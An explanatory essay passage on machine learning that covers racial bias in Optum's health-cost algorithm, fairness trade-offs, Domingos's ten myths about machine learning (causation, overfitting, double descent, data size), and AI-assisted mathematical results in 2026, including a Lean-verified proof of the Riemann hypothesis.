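Lin also criticises the opposite argument, that a model can't understand anything because it has no body and merely predicts words. He distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the experience a person has. In the functional sense, a model can understand a good deal about chemistry, and people can test how much. Lin adds that current models are not conscious, but comparing artificial neurons with real ones can't settle that question.

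### Data and objectivity

Trained models can reflect human prejudice, though some people trust them because they think a computer has no prejudices and works only from data. A model does apply the same formula to everyone, but people decide what it should predict, and the data record how people have treated one another. A model can still be more accurate than people. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and researcher at Berkeley, told a US Senate committee about one that he and colleagues had trained to predict sudden cardiac death from heart traces. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he says it does far better than existing methods, which rely largely on human judgement.

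*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital studied, the program automatically identified patients for this care if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for their patients above the 55th.

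The researchers had records for 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Vendors often keep such programs secret, but the researchers could see this one's inputs, its predictions, what it was designed to predict and what later happened to the patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

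The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. In the simulation, this raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program didn't use race as an input. The problem was that it predicted the next year's medical costs, which its makers used as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. But although all the patients had insurance, care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including black patients' difficulty getting to appointments, their distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treated them.

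Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't take time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, although that patient may need more help. Checking its predictions against the bills would not reveal the problem.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data. They used the same method and left out race each time, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

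| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these outcomes might seem reasonable to a developer, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of black patients in the group. A hospital that compared the models only on how well they predicted costs would have picked the first.

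The program's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

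According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, defended the model as "highly predictive of cost" and said hospitals should also rely on doctors' knowledge of their patients. The first point is true but doesn't answer the criticism. As for the second, the doctors had corrected little of the bias. The study found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

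The same article quotes the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard, who said that Optum's program used rules and wasn't AI. Even if she is right, the three models the researchers trained show that the choice of outcome has the same effect in machine learning.

In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the program as Impact Pro. In 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many of the biased programs his team had studied were still in use. He said it was unclear whether this program was still on sale, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

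The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires American hospitals and other health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A court struck down other parts of the regulations in 2025, but the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remain in force. This duty would cover Optum's program, which used age and sex. It might not cover a cost model that uses none of the listed inputs, even though such a model could still underestimate black patients' needs.

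Obermeyer proposes checking outputs instead. Developers would have to state exactly what a model predicts, so they couldn't sell a prediction of costs as a prediction of "health needs". Independent testers would then measure its accuracy for different groups of patients. He points out that this wouldn't require opening the black box or revealing trade secrets. His study supports the idea, because the program's main fault was what it predicted, which the developer could have disclosed in one sentence.

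Choosing the right outcome still leaves a decision about what counts as fair. Suppose 60% of the borrowers whom the bank rates high-risk default, and 20% of those it rates low-risk do, in both of two ethnic groups. The rating means the same thing for everyone. But the bank rates 50 of every 100 people in the first group high-risk and only 20 of every 100 in the second:

| | First group | Second group |
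| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would repay | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, rated high-risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly rated high-risk | 33% | 11% |

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that ProPublica and Northpointe were using these two standards in their dispute over COMPAS. No model can satisfy both except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same default rate. The bank could use different cutoffs to bring the error rates closer together, but a high-risk rating would then mean something different for each group.

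## Misconceptions about what machine learning can and cannot do

People both underestimate and overestimate what machine learning can do. In *Ten Myths About Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos responded to ten common misconceptions. The website KDnuggets reposted the list in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT came out, so its claims can now be compared with later developments.

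| Myth | Domingos's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Machine learning just summarises data | Its main purpose is to predict |
| It finds only correlations between pairs of events | It also finds rules that combine several conditions |
| It finds correlations but never causes | It can try out actions and observe the results |
| It can't predict events it has never seen | It can work out what known causes will lead to |
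| More data means more false patterns | More variables can do that, but more cases help |
| It ignores existing knowledge | Some methods start from what experts know |
| People can't understand the models | They can understand some of them |
| Simpler models are more accurate | Complicated ones sometimes predict better |
| People can take the patterns at face value | A slight change in the data may produce a different rule |
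| Superhuman intelligence is coming soon | Computers still have no common sense |

The CORELS rule list for predicting arrests combines age, sex and past offences, and anyone can read it. It is still unwise to take a learned rule at face value, because many models with almost the same accuracy may rely on different variables.

### Correlation and causation

A model can predict an outcome well without containing any information about what causes it. Suppose the invented bank sends some borrowers a letter about their repayments, and has these records for 1,000 people:

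| | Got a letter | Defaulted | Got no letter | Defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid late | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Paid on time | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | **500** | **125 (25%)** | **500** | **80 (16%)** |

People who got a letter defaulted more often overall. But they defaulted less often than other late payers if they had paid late, and less often than other punctual payers if they had paid on time. At least two stories fit these numbers:

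- *Late payments led to letters.* Staff wrote mainly to people who had already fallen behind. The bank should then compare people with the same payment record, and the letters appear to help. If it wrote to everyone, 17.5% would default, compared with 25% if it wrote to no one.
- *Letters led to late payments.* The letter mentioned a grace period, and many people who would have paid on time used it and fell behind. The late payments are then part of the harm the letter did, so the bank should compare everyone who got a letter with everyone who didn't. Writing to everyone would lead to 25% defaulting, compared with 16% if it wrote to no one.

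The two stories lead to opposite advice, but both match the table exactly. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the bank choose between them, and neither would testing how accurately a model predicts default.

An experiment would show whether the bank's letters affect defaults. The bank could toss a coin for each new borrower to decide who gets a letter. Payment habits can't affect a coin toss, so any difference in defaults too large to be luck must come from the letters. Domingos points out that many machine learning systems run experiments like this. For example, online shops try different ways of presenting a product and keep the one that sells best. It is therefore false that machine learning can never find causes. But the experiment is what makes this possible, and the same program trained only on the bank's old records would not have that advantage.

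Domingos adds that a computer can sometimes discover causes from past data alone. This requires assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. If the dates showed that the late payments came before the letters, the bank could rule out the second story. It would still have to assume that nothing else affected both the letters and the defaults. For example, staff might have written to people who phoned to say they had lost their jobs, but not recorded the calls.

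*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) lists the difference between prediction and causal inference among the principles that people commonly miss. Overlooking this difference could have led a hospital to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma.

### New cases and new conditions

Almost every case a model receives is new in some way. *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) describes a spam filter that records whether each of 100,000 words appears in an email. There are 2^100,000 possible combinations, so a new email will hardly ever have the same combination as an earlier one. Even 100 yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a million training examples cover almost none of them.

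Training data alone can't determine what to predict for cases it doesn't include. A program also has to make assumptions, such as that similar cases usually have similar outcomes. If "prize" and "bank details" each make an email more likely to be spam, a filter can flag an email that contains both, even if no training email did. Machine learning often handles such new combinations of familiar features well.

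A change in conditions is harder because it can make the assumption false. Suppose the bank trained its model in years when house prices were rising. Borrowers who lost their jobs could sell their homes and repay, so job losses had little effect on defaults. If prices then fell, such borrowers would be unable to repay. The model would underestimate their risk because its training data included many people who lost their jobs but none who couldn't sell their homes.

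The accuracy of the model that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism fell from 94% to 57.3% on websites, which lacked the message headers it relied on.

Domingos argues that a program can predict an unseen event by combining known causes. If A causes B and B causes C, it can predict that A will lead to C, as long as both links still hold in the new conditions. His other example, the housing crash of 2008, is less convincing because it doesn't show that a machine learning model predicted the crash. He says that many people predicted it, though the flawed risk models at most banks did not.

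Rudin and Carlson say that training data almost never come from exactly the population a model will be used on, but that models typically work if the difference isn't too large. A developer often can't tell how large the difference is until somebody has checked the model's predictions in the new setting.

### Overfitting and the number of parameters

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new cases. In Domingos's example, a program produces a model that is 100% accurate on the training data but only 50% accurate on new data, when it could have produced one that was 75% accurate on both. The invented bank's model that memorised old loans overfitted in this way.

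Many people conclude that a model with more parameters must overfit more. A standard theorem, which Rudin and Carlson call the Occam's Razor Bound, seems to support them:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

N is the number of models the program could have chosen, n is the number of training cases, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Suppose the bank has 10,000 old loans and sets δ at 5%. A score with five fixed lines, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5, has 161,051 possible versions. The theorem then limits the gap between the two errors to 2.7 percentage points. For the bank's small neural network, with 12,301 parameters of 16 bits each, the limit is 261 points, which is useless because no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the network will do well or badly on new loans.

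Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested what happens as models grow. In one experiment they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Their model put each image through a number of fixed, random calculations, then learned how much weight to give each result. They varied the number of calculations:

| Random calculations | Fit to the training images | Error on new images |
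| --- | --- | --- |
| Well below 10,000 | Imperfect | Falls at first, then rises |
| About 10,000 | Just becomes exact | Reaches a peak, where the model can't classify digits at all |
| Well above 10,000 | Exact | Falls again, to below its earlier low point |

Researchers call this pattern double descent. In an ordinary neural network trained on 4,000 images, the error on new images peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or only about 50 neurons, because the network had to match ten outputs for each image, one per digit. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in random forests.

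The researchers' explanation is that larger models have more ways to fit the training data exactly. A model that is barely large enough has very few, and may have to bend into a strange shape to pass through every point, while a larger model has many, so the training method can find a smoother one. When the researchers fitted curves to ten points, a curve with 4,000 parameters was visibly smoother than one with 40, and a measure of the size of its weights was 159 rather than 695. For simple models like these, they deliberately chose the smallest weights that fit. They cite evidence that the usual way of training neural networks tends toward similar solutions, though nobody fully understood why.

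OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports the same pattern in larger networks, including networks trained on photographs, some of which researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trained for longer.

Many researchers treated double descent as one of the great mysteries of neural networks, but some now consider it less strange. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before Belkin's work and shows that it also occurs in linear models. It argues that larger models can fit the training data equally well while being easier to compress, so in one sense they are simpler. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. It adds that studies of how language models improve with size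 generally don't find double descent, and that it rarely appears in practice, partly because engineers often stop training before a model fits every example.

Even a model with billions of parameters may be too small to fit all its training data exactly, as Llama 3.1 8B is. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit a collection of a million photographs in a thousand categories, which was more than many image networks had at the time. They argued that the older view of overfitting was the better guide when a network was too small to fit its data.

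Domingos was therefore right that simpler models aren't always more accurate. He mentioned powerful methods that keep adding to a model after it fits the training data perfectly. But simple models can be more accurate when data are scarce. His 2012 article describes an experiment in which if-then rules determined every outcome. With up to 1,000 examples, a simple method that couldn't represent those rules was more accurate than a program designed to learn rules, because the program needed more data to avoid overfitting.

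### More cases and more variables

"More data" can mean more cases, such as extra borrowers, or more variables for each case. Domingos argues that more cases reduce the risk of finding false patterns, while more variables can increase it.

Suppose a bank records many facts that have nothing to do with default, each as random as a coin toss. Each fact has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of perfectly matching the outcomes of 10 borrowers. The table shows how many perfect matches the bank should expect by chance.

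| Borrowers | 1,000 irrelevant variables | 1,000,000 irrelevant variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.98 | 977 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Adding variables increases the number of false patterns, but adding a few more borrowers removes nearly all of them. If the program also looks for rules that combine two variables, it has many more chances to find a false pattern, because 1,000 variables form almost 500,000 pairs. Investors can make the same mistake when they take a fund manager's luck for skill. Domingos imagines 1,000 funds that each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that at least one of them beats it ten years in a row is 62%.

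Irrelevant variables can also hide real patterns. Domingos describes a program that predicts each case from the most similar past one. If the outcome depends on only two variables and the data include 98 others, the program mostly matches cases on variables that don't matter, and its predictions become little better than random.

Training on more cases usually helps, but not always. OpenAI found that more data sometimes made a network worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that this can happen even with a plain weighted sum. With 1,000 variables, going from 500 cases to 1,000 can increase the error, because at about 1,000 cases the formula can only just fit them all. Adding many more cases brings the error down again. Engineers can usually avoid this rise in error with methods such as penalising large weights.

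Adding more cases also doesn't fix data that record the wrong thing. The racial bias in Optum's program, for example, persisted across millions of patients because the program predicted costs.

Domingos's reply also leaves out false alarms. He mentions the fear that the US National Security Agency becomes more likely to mark an innocent person as a possible terrorist as it examines more phone records. He answers that rules learned from more people have stronger support. That is true, but even a good rule flags more innocent people when an agency applies it to more of them. A rule that wrongly flags one person in 100,000 would flag 3,000 in a population of 300 million.

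### Whether AI can only recombine what it was given

Another common belief, which isn't on Domingos's list, is that AI can only recombine what people have already given it. Mathematics is a good test of this, because people can often tell whether a result is new and a computer can check whether it is correct.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, the function meets the conjecture's condition but sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. The article counts the counterexample, which fits in a single social media post, among a series of breakthroughs by large language models.

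Most later results were not counterexamples, which a sceptic might say take patient searching and no new ideas to find. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

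On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

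Claude could not have copied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. It is harder to judge how much of the thinking was new. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new, and guided the work to a similar situation for the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

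The argument derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. The method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested how long a chain of operations called theta lifts should be to play the same role. Alpöge said Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as that one.

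Mathematicians do much of their work by connecting old ideas. The use of Stepanov's method and theta lifts here could be called recombination, since both already existed. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. If "recombination" includes such connections, being restricted to it is not much of a limit.

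Mathematicians had also credited Claude with a new idea before the full proof. In August it made progress on a narrower question about the zeta function. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic described the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

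Alpöge chose the direction of the proof, so these results don't show that AI can do without people. They also don't show that AI can be equally inventive where nobody can check the answer. A model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and keep the one that passes a check, but there is no such check for a novelist's or a diplomat's work.

A proof can also be public and certainly correct while its main ideas remain unclear, much as a neural network with published weights can be hard to understand. Reading 17 million lines at one a second would take about 197 days without sleep, and when Williams wrote, four days after the release, mathematicians couldn't yet say what new ideas the proof would give them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who come to understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers will be able to do new things with them, some of practical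 value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

### Superhuman intelligence and common sense

The last myth on Domingos's list was that machine learning would soon produce superhuman intelligence. He accepted that computers could do many narrow tasks very well, but wrote that they "still have no common sense" and that nobody really knew how to teach it to them.

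If "soon" meant within five years, he was right, and no system had surpassed people at everything by the end of 2026 either. But his reason holds up poorly now, because models have learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text. A current chatbot can usually explain why someone shouldn't carry soup in a paper bag or phone a friend at 3 a.m. to ask about a recipe. Models' abilities are still uneven, and Williams suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

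AI is already superhuman in some areas. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Only a few years earlier, people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, the big news was that they had matched the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to come much later than 2026. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave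 a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%.

People disagree about what the proof implies for superhuman intelligence in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can test conclusively, including making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but also thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

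Because the forecasts failed, it is hard to justify calling it a myth that AI will soon surpass people at everything. But the forecasts were about one problem, so their failure doesn't show that this will happen. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how much of AI research has clear tests. Writing faster code has clear tests, but deciding which research questions are worth asking may not.

Domingos's points about false patterns and experiments rest on arithmetic and logic, and they are as true now as they were in 2017. His remark about common sense described what computers could do at the time. Corrections of that kind need a date, and some now become outdated within months. In August 2026, Scientific American's report on Claude's work corrected exaggerated claims by saying that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, but Alpöge released the proof about three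 months later.
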